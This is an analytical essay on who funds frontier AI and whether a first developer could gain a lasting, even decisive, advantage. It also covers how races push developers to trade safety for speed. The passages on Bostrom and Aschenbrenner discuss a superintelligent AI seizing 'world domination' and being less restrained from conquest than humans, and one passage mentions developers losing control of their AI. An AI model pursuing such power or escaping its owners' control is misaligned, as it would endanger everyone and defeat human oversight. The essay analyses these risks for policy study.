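# Public and private funding of transformative AI, and how races shape who controls it

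## Who pays for frontier AI, and the terms of the debate

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People disagree about whether today's systems are the beginning of it, but a small number of companies, most of them American, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the chips and buildings that might produce it. Governments increasingly believe the technology could decide the balance of power between countries. Most of the money is now private, though for much of the field's history most of it came from governments, and public and private funding are still not fully separate.

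### Terms

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" while setting priorities for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His loose definition is AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which a system meets by passing any one of these tests:

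- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

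Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Definitions vary, and Karnofsky used Wikipedia's wording of the time, which required a machine to perform any intellectual task a human can. A system could be transformative and still fall well short of that. One of his examples is a system that reads scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science enormously without having the rest of a person's abilities. The distinction matters for funding because a state might pay a lot for a narrow surveillance system that no investor in office software would fund.

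Transformative AI is defined by its effect, so nobody can confidently apply the label until that effect has arrived. Spending figures therefore cover AI or data centres in general, with no reliable way to separate out the part that goes towards transformative AI.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and finds that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples.

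Public funding is money the state provides through grants, contracts, subsidies, loans, state laboratories or state-owned shares. Private funding comes from investors, lenders, customers or a company's own profits.

Whoever funds an organisation may get a claim on its profits or control rights, which are the power to decide what it does, such as by appointing its board, setting its budget or holding back a product. An ordinary share carries a little of both, which is probably why people confuse them, but lawyers can separate them fairly easily. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes that governments hold small non-voting stakes in AI companies through a ring-fenced public fund, which would give the state a return but no say. Control without a claim on profits is also common. A defence ministry that is a company's biggest customer, or an export-control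 office that decides where the company may sell, can steer it without owning any shares.

### From state grants to company laboratories

From the 1960s, the US Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) and the National Science Foundation funded much of the university research from which the field developed. Corporate funding overtook theirs in the 2010s. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind for $500 million, and the backers of OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a non-profit, pledged $1 billion. In 2016, Karnofsky quoted a prominent researcher's guess that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the 1950s.

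In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 machines that operated between 2019 and early 2025 and sorted them by owner. Companies held less than 40% of the total computing performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines with mixed ownership made up the rest.

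The lead among individual machines also passed from government to companies. In 2019 the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with hardware worth about $200 million. In March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI with 200,000 AI chips at an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, and El Capitan reaches 22% of Colossus's performance. Leading government systems still became 1.9 times as powerful each year, but leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful.

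The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so its exact percentages are uncertain. It probably understates the private share, if anything, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. A larger problem for studying control is that ownership is a poor guide to use. A ministry or university can rent time on a private machine through a cloud company, although Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips is usually beyond an academic budget.

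Newer figures on the models themselves point the same way. Of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 that Stanford HAI sorts by sector, 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, and one from academia alone. (The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, so this is a curated list and no census.)

Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to commerce. Early products such as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, persuaded investors that people would pay for AI. Companies used the investment to buy larger computers and build more capable models, which attracted more users and more investment. Government research budgets did not benefit from a comparable cycle.

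### The scale of spending

The largest private sums are now the capital spending of four American companies on lasting assets such as servers, chips and data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, an analyst's running tally, puts their combined plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion as of the end of October. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, gives a matching figure of more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier.

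Public totals are older and patchier. The table sets the most recent ones beside the company plans.

| Spending | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, capital spending plan | 2026 | $220 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), capital spending plan | 2026 | $195–205 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Microsoft, capital spending plan | 2026 | $170 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Meta, capital spending plan | 2026 | $135–145 billion | Fitzgerald |
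| US federal AI grants | 2024 | $5.1 billion | Stanford HAI |
| US federal AI contracts and similar agreements | 2024 | $0.8 billion | Stanford HAI |
| UK public AI contracts | 2024 | $0.45 billion | Stanford HAI |
| German public AI contracts | 2024 | $0.21 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Chinese government guidance funds, investment in AI companies | 2000–2023, whole period | $184 billion (estimate) | Stanford HAI |

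Comparing the companies' 2026 spending with the government's 2024 spending overstates the gap. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, which is still more than forty times the $5.9 billion that the US government put into AI awards that year.

Capital spending and research grants are not directly comparable, even within a single year. About 65% of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest went on data centres with lives of seven to forty years. Much of that capacity serves cloud customers and ordinary products, and Amazon's total includes spending outside its cloud business. Capital spending also excludes researchers' salaries, whereas grants mostly pay people and are spent by the time the project ends. The median US federal AI grant is about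 $304,000. The ratio of forty to one is therefore a poor measure of who pays for ideas, though it is a fair measure of who can afford a frontier data centre.

The public funding figures in this comparison are also too low, by an unknown amount. The American figure covers grants, contracts and Other Transaction Agreements, which are contracts that free agencies from the standard purchasing rules. It excludes loans, tax breaks and share purchases. It also ends in 2024, before the White House gave the Department of Energy an AI-for-science programme called the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The European figures leave out grants and often record a contract's maximum value instead of the amount spent.

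Public and private funding are hardest to tell apart in China. State-run investment funds, called guidance funds, buy stakes in companies, so the money looks private by the time a laboratory spends it. Stanford HAI warns that figures for private investment probably understate what China spends.

Stanford HAI compares $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 with $20.4 billion of federal AI awards over the twelve years to 2024. The private figure is the money that investors put into AI companies. AI start-ups spend much of what they raise on renting computers from cloud companies, so adding this figure to the cloud companies' capital spending would count some dollars twice.

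Until recently the largest companies could pay for their data centres from their earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, capital spending by the four companies and Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI among others, was $556.9 billion, more than their $542.9 billion of cash from operations, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Spending had not exceeded operating cash since 2011. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found in company filings that only Microsoft covered its spending from operations in the latest quarter. The others drew on reserves or raised money. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

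This gives outsiders some leverage they lacked when profits covered the costs. In a November Bank of America survey of fund managers, cited by PYMNTS, only 16% wanted companies to raise capital spending.

### Public and private are not two boxes

Several funding arrangements mix state and private money, falling between a university grant and a company listed on the stock market. It is often hard to tell who makes the decisions from who pays. The terms below are typical, but individual deals vary.

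| Form | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant (a National Science Foundation award) | A state agency | Usually the university, which publishes most of the findings | The agency chooses topics and winners; the researcher runs the work |
| Contract (software for a defence ministry) | A state agency, from its purchasing budget | The state gets the product or a licence; the company often keeps the underlying technology | The agency writes the requirements; the company decides how to meet them |
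| Subsidised compute (the IndiaAI Mission) | The state, in free or cheap computer time | Normally the user, though the state may ask for something back | The state decides who gets access; the user decides what to train |
| State shareholding (the US stake in Intel) | The state, in cash or in aid that it converts into shares | The company, and through it all the shareholders | The board; the state has a vote only if its shares carry one |
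| State-owned investment fund (Gulf sovereign wealth funds, Chinese guidance funds) | The state, often beside private investors | The company, with the fund owning part of it | Fund managers pick the companies, under whatever instructions the state gives them |
| State laboratory (Oak Ridge) | The state budget | The state owns the machines; a contractor may hold patents | The ministry sets the mission; at Oak Ridge an outside contractor manages the laboratory |
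| Listed company (Alphabet, Microsoft) | Customers, shareholders and lenders | The company | Executives and the board; founders too, where their shares carry extra votes |
| Start-up (Sarvam AI in India) | Venture investors, larger companies, early customers | The company | Founders and the board, subject to vetoes that investors negotiate |

Organisations tend to fit in several rows. Sarvam AI is a start-up with private investors, but it has also received public support, and Kalash cites reports that the Indian government may take a small stake in return. Sarvam would then also appear under subsidised compute and state shareholding, even though its engineers would be doing the same work.

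Pilz and colleagues class a private supercomputer as mixed only if more than 25% of its funding came from a government, so one that got 20% from a government subsidy counts as private. This threshold is reasonable, but a different one would change the private and mixed shares.

Kalash goes further and argues that the nationalisation of AI has already begun, counting subsidies, dependence on state purchasing, export controls and national-security vetoes as its early forms. The trend is real, but "nationalisation" seems too strong a word for it, since by that definition most defence and energy companies are already half nationalised. The term is more useful in its narrower sense of the state taking over ownership or control of a private company, which excludes grants and non-voting shares.

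### Three questions

Private money dominates, while states seek a larger role. How much this matters depends on three questions that cannot be answered from spending figures. The first is whether it matters who develops transformative AI first. If rivals can copy a new system within months, $200 billion a year may buy little more than a short head start, and much of the argument for haste falls away for companies and governments alike. The second is how a race affects the competitors, especially how much time they are willing to spend on testing before release. The third is what difference the source of the money makes, including whether a public laboratory would develop transformative AI sooner or later than a company, whether it would build something different, and who would be able to tell it to stop.

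## Whether the first developer gains a lasting advantage

A first-mover advantage is the benefit of developing a technology before rivals do. It usually wears off, because rivals copy the product or find another way to make it. Some writers expect transformative AI to be an exception, with a lead that rivals could never close.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has one when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He argued that the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, might well gain such an advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises the argument for an online reading group and includes a dissent.

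To estimate the gap between the leading project and the next, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important, including the fission bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The second country developed each one between one month and five years after the first. He concluded that a lag of a few months to a few years is typical.

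Whether a lag of that length matters depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects go through it side by side. Bostrom describes the speed with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimisation power" for the skilled effort that goes into improving the system and "recalcitrance" for how hard the system is to improve. He calls the point at which the AI starts contributing more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does the crossover. If recalcitrance then stays constant, capability grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance keeps falling, capability grows even faster. In one illustration, a system that used to double in capability every 18 months becomes a thousand times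 more capable in the 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom chose those numbers to show the shape of the curve, and he says that nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves at this stage.

His most useful example is a transition of intermediate speed, which takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader starts six months ahead, so both projects are in transition at once and the race looks close. But when the leader reaches superintelligence, the follower is still three months short of its own crossover. Because progress speeds up near the end, an ordinary lead becomes a very large gap in capability.

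Rivals could still close the gap by copying the leader. They can hire its staff, read its papers or steal its files, and even learning that something is possible helps them. Bostrom accepts this but doubts that copying gets steadily easier as the leader pulls away. A rival that is far behind may steal a design but lack the tools to use it. He adds that an AI might keep secrets better than a human organisation, since it has no unhappy employees for a rival to bribe. That would help only late in the process, because today's AI companies employ many people who change jobs.

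Finally, the leader has to use its lead. Bostrom says people tend not to seize power even when they could because they dislike risking everything on one gamble, cannot foresee the result, fear betrayal by their fellow conspirators, and know that conquest kills people. He thinks these concerns would restrain a superintelligent AI much less, and that a large enough technological lead would make conquest easier for humans too. He calls the outcome a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democracy or a tyranny.

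In a dissent that Grace published, AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition. He says a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and normally earns more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

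The multiple in Christiano's estimate now looks too high. A project with Amazon's or Alphabet's 2026 capital budget, around $200 billion, would need only a fifty-fold increase to reach the same output, though that is still a large increase and only part of the budget goes to frontier AI. His broader point about selling has held up better, since the leading companies sell access to their models and their investors expect them to.

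One member of the reading group objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies. Christiano replied that a government would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to start stealing the world's resources. The first developer may therefore not be the one that keeps the advantage. Grace makes the related point that AI systems could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because thousands of separate owners might control them.

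In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that Bostrom's conclusion could hold without a sudden jump, because one project could get far enough ahead even if AI progressed gradually. A few months later he decided that a key argument was "importantly flawed". *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains why and offers an improved version. Any such argument has to address the possibility that copying speeds up along with invention, so that a lead that used to last two years lasts two months.

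### The military version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that he expects superintelligence to give its holder a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. His main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons a few decades more advanced than Iraq's won the ground war in about a hundred hours. He argues that if superintelligence does decades of military research in a few years, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive. He also expects the leader's economy to pull far ahead within a decade.

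Supporters of an AI race seldom use Bostrom's term, according to *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". This is a milder idea if it means being able to win a conventional war, but being able to disarm a nuclear power would come close to what Bostrom described.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks the argument for a lasting advantage fails when rivals have nuclear weapons. In his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that AGI would allow neither a reliable disarming first strike nor a perfect defence. An attacker would have to destroy virtually every warhead at the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. The defender can use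 decoys, move its weapons at random, take its systems off networks and find other means of delivery. A state with a vastly larger economy and a better conventional army still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Aschenbrenner disagrees. He thinks better sensors could locate even the quietest missile submarines, the weapons a defender relies on most. Nobody can settle this in advance, but Fearon's point about rehearsal seems strong. A superintelligence might well be sure its plan would work, but the politicians who had to approve it would have no good way to check.

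A lead could also endanger whoever holds it before it becomes useful. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that states act on what they believe about a rival's capabilities. A government that feared a disarming strike might attack first, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the danger to China from artificial superintelligence (ASI) comes from the size of the gap in capabilities rather than from which country develops ASI first. If the United States developed it a week earlier and China stayed nearly level afterwards, China would probably remain a great power. A small lead is alarming mainly if automated AI research then widens it.

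### RAND's economic model

In February 2026, RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), which models whether an early economic lead widens or shrinks. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which could be single countries or blocs. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy makes its early lead grow by itself, so that the follower cannot catch up in any period that matters. Sytsma stresses that this is a capacity for dominance, which the leader may or may not want to use.

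He tracks three gaps:

- The technology gap, *x*, is how much better the leader's AI is.
- The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
- The hardware gap, *h*, is how much more computing capacity the leader has to run it on.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gaps change over time as follows, with the subscripts on λ simplified:

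- Technology: d*x*/d*t* = φ + λ₁*x* + β · min(*z*, *h*)
- Deployment: d*z*/d*t* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ · max(*z* − *h*, 0)
- Hardware: d*h*/d*t* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ and ψ) is the head start, an outside push that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. The letter *y* is the income gap. If investors can move capital quickly and it costs the same in both economies, *y* is simply *x* + *z*. If capital moves slowly, the income gap takes longer to open. The other symbols stand for the feedbacks:

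| Symbol | Feedback in words | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | The technology gap acting on itself: below zero, rivals catch up; above zero, better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Better AI spreads further through the economy | 0 to 1 |
| λ₂ | The deployment gap shrinks as the leader's market fills up and the follower imitates | −0.36 to −0.09 |
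| τ | A shortage of chips, data centres or power holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Higher income pays for more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λ₃ | The hardware gap shrinks as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |

The minimum in the first equation means that a country learns only from the AI it runs, so planned deployment does not improve the technology until the hardware exists.

In the simplest case, the technology gap only decays, as a first-mover advantage ordinarily does. If λ₁ is −0.14 and the other terms are zero, the gap halves in about five years (ln 2 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 4.95). Because the gap is a logarithm, a leader whose AI was four times as productive as a rival's would be twice as productive after five years and about 1.4 times as productive after ten.

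In the second case, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel, the gaps in technology and deployment both decay faster, at 0.2 a year. But each also feeds the other at a rate of 0.9. Suppose both gaps stand at 0.10. Over a year, decay initially removes 0.02 from each gap at an annual rate, while the other gap adds 0.09. The lead grows, even though rivals are copying the technology and the AI does nothing to improve itself. The general condition, as long as hardware is plentiful, is that the product of the two cross-feedbacks exceeds the product of the two decay rates:

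βρ > λ₁λ₂, here 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 against 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

With these values and unlimited hardware, the equations imply that the logarithmic gap doubles about once a year. Eventually the leader runs short of chips or electricity, and a different loop takes over: income buys hardware, hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves the AI. The follower also has to buy hardware, but has less income. With Sytsma's flywheel values (μ is 0.1, and the hardware gap also decays at 0.2), the doubling time lengthens to about four and a half years. In this example, a hardware shortage slows the leader a lot, but the follower never catches up.

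Few of these values come from measurement. Sytsma based the decay of the deployment gap on how quickly people adopted smartphones, and the range for hardware investment runs from roughly today's share of world output up to wartime mobilisation. For β and ρ, which drive the flywheel, he says there is no empirical precedent at all. He therefore ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing every uncertain value at random from its range. These are the results for the runs in which capital moves quickly:

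| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start makes the extreme outcome more common but hardly changes how often the gap closes. Slow capital delays the divergence, and with a six-month head start, 44.8% of the slow-capital runs reach a 100-fold gap. In the runs that diverge more slowly (the middle column), the leader's income after 20 years is on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

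These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew each value uniformly and independently, which made every point in a range equally likely, however implausible. This matters most for λ₁, since a positive value alone makes the lead grow and 62.5% of the range is positive. The choice of range therefore determined most of the divergence.

Sytsma derived the top of that range from estimates that automation could speed up AI software progress three- to sixfold. He then assumed that half of this progress counts towards general technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. He presents both fractions as assumptions, and changing either would change the headline figures considerably. He wanted to find out which mechanisms produce lasting leads and did not offer a forecast.

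The results are closer to Bostrom's view of the mechanism than Sytsma's summary suggests. Sytsma stresses that dominance does not require self-improving AI, and the flywheel example shows this is possible. But 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap (96%) included self-improvement. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the other 82 runs, and the flywheel alone accounted for two.

Sytsma also tested two intervention packages, applied once the leader's income was five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" represents tight controls on advanced chips and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of third countries. Even strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap in only 11.5% of runs with self-improving AI. In runs without self-improving AI, strong denial prevented it in 92.8% and weak denial in 30.1%. Containment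 did much worse in both sets of runs.

With self-improving AI, strong denial that begins early prevents the extreme gap about a quarter of the time, and that share falls quickly as the gap grows. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force, which seems right for self-improving AI. Without self-improvement, however, the strength of the policy matters a great deal, and strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points. There are only about eighty such runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

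Some of the model's assumptions favour lasting dominance. AI can replace all human labour, and the feedbacks stay equally strong however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap could end up very large but finite instead of growing forever. He also leaves out alliances and most trade. When he relaxes the assumption about labour, dominance remains possible, though there is no general rule about whether it becomes harder. He also assumes that AI systems stay under their owners' control. A leader that lost control of its AI would lose its advantage, and this becomes more likely if racing leads developers to take less care.

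### Ding's case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that historians and governments pay too much attention to who invents things. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. They raise a country's power mainly through diffusion, as ordinary firms across the economy learn to use them. Diffusion takes decades.

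In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding argues that this happened because American firms, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers, spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. A century later Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, despite many Americans' expectations. Ding gives much of the credit to the wider spread of computing in the American economy. On this view, a country that wants to benefit from AI should worry less about having the best laboratory and more about training many competent engineers.

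Christiano discusses the diffusion of technology to rivals, which shrinks a lead, while Ding mostly discusses diffusion within a country, which can create one. Sytsma includes both, using λ₁ for the leak to rivals and *z* for the domestic spread. Ding's evidence therefore counts against the idea that the inventor automatically wins, but it does not show that leads fail to last, since the American lead he describes lasted for generations.

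A supporter of Bostrom would reply to Ding that AI, unlike machine tools, can speed up its own diffusion. Machine tools spread slowly because firms needed people who understood the new technology, and those people took years to train. An AI that can do the work of an engineer can also do much of the work of installing itself, so the country that builds it would have a head start in diffusion as well as in invention.

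This reply is reasonable for AGI but weaker for anything short of that. A hospital adopting AI still has to change its records, rules and staff habits, and a better model does only some of that. If transformative AI arrives as a long series of partial improvements, Ding's history is probably a better guide than Bostrom's scenarios.

### What the nuclear monopoly bought

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It gained surprisingly little from this monopoly, which is the closest thing to a historical test of decisive strategic advantage.

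In 1946 the Americans offered to give up their nuclear monopoly under the Baruch Plan, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency, with no veto for the great powers over violations. Stalin expected to be outvoted and refused. The monopoly did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support in February 1948, or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June. It may have discouraged an attack on Western Europe while the Americans were sending most of their soldiers home, but nobody knows whether Stalin was planning one.

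Secrecy did not hold back the Soviet bomb. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) recounts how Soviet spies, chiefly the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied detailed information about the American project. Physicists abroad had also guessed that the project existed when their American colleagues stopped publishing. Stalin approved a Soviet project as early as 1942 but massively increased its resources only after Hiroshima, which showed him that the bomb worked and gave him a reason to hurry.

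Bostrom replies that the United States may have had a decisive advantage and chosen not to use it. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated threatening or launching a first strike before the Soviet Union could arm itself. The harm would have been almost unthinkable, and Bostrom thinks a leader that could disarm everyone without killing anyone would find it much easier to use its advantage.

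It is unclear whether the United States really had this option. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and aircraft would have had to carry them past Soviet defences. A reader in Grace's group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Losing several cities might have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. A monopoly on a weapon gives less advantage than it seems to when the owner has few of them and the other side has a very large army.

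The comparison with AI is also imperfect in a way that favors Bostrom's argument, because a stock of atomic bombs did not help the Americans design the next bomb faster, whereas a lead in AI might speed up further research. In Sytsma's terms, the Americans had a large head start but almost no feedback. The episode is therefore good evidence that leaders hesitate and that secrets leak, but poor evidence about a technology that improves itself.

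### How far behind the followers are

The most direct evidence about AI comes from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and some developers publish them so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model. The time it takes the best open-weight model to match the best closed one roughly measures how quickly frontier capabilities reach everyone else.

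Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024 and at an average of about three months in October 2025, the latter using an index that combines many tests. Because the two studies used different methods, the lag may have shrunk less than the estimates imply. Both sides have also released newer models since then. Both estimates are much shorter than the four years of the nuclear monopoly, and neither is evidence that an ordinary lead in today's AI lasts long.

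This comparison may be misleading because it covers only released models, and developers may use better ones internally. Developers of open models can also tune them to do well on popular tests, which makes them look closer to the leading models than they are. Some also train on the answers of closed models, which is a cheap way to follow the leader but depends on the leader continuing to sell access. Leading companies might well stop selling it if they became convinced that a decisive advantage was within reach.

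A follower that downloads the leader's published weights still needs data centres to run the model. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run far fewer copies, and in Sytsma's equations it would fall behind on deployment even with no technology gap. So the hardware loop could favour the leader even if every model leaked.

The largest uncertainty is whether a follower a few months behind the leader can stay competitive. If capability doubles every year, a follower three months behind is about 84% as capable as the leader. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would leave the follower only an eighth as capable. The short lags measured so far come from a period in which human researchers set the direction of most AI research. They are good evidence against a lasting lead under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI systems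 did most of the research.

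## How a race trades safety for speed

Developers who believe that finishing first brings a lasting advantage have a reason to hurry, whether or not they are right. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of what developers give up when they hurry. These models are useful mainly for working out which circumstances make competitors careful or reckless. They make poor forecasts because nobody can check them against a finished race and most of their numbers are assumptions.

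### The leader's margin

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of how careful the other teams were.

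A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At zero enmity, a team does not mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it has to work out when the second team would rather take less care over safety to get ahead than lose.

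1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only with a safety level just below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions.
2. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's success.
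4. The second team stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader chooses the highest level that satisfies this condition:

leader's safety = min(1, Δ ÷ *e*)

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.5. The second team then gains nothing by overtaking, because winning with a safety level of 0.3 is worth 0.3, and losing is worth the same (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the second team would overtake, because winning would be worth 0.6 and losing only 0.48.

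A long lead therefore protects everyone, because it gives the leader time to take precautions. By the same reasoning, the short lags between leading models and their followers are dangerous, because a leader with a rival close behind can take very few precautions without losing its lead.

### More teams and more information

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that ability matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety. They solved the model for three states of knowledge, and their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

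| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

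Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions. A team in that situation only slightly improves its odds by cutting safety, whereas a team that knows its rival is just ahead knows that one more cut would win the race. Full information can be safer or riskier than private information, and it is safer when both enmity and μ are low.

"Racing to the Precipice" argues that a team might not know its own capability because AI researchers know their resources but not how hard the problem is. That was a fair description in 2013. Companies now constantly compare their models on public tests, which puts them closer to the last column, although they may keep better models to themselves.

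### Two countries deciding whether to accelerate

Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose any level of safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), instead models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and developing it at an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk.

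The first country to develop transformative AI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger of catastrophe.

When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating improves a country's odds by 0.5 − *x* and costs it *c*. It therefore accelerates if

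(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

When the rival accelerates, the country pays *c* in any case, so it always does better to accelerate too. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, which makes the left-hand side 1.6. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows:

| What the two countries do | Payoff if *c* is 1 | Payoff if *c* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
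| Only its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |
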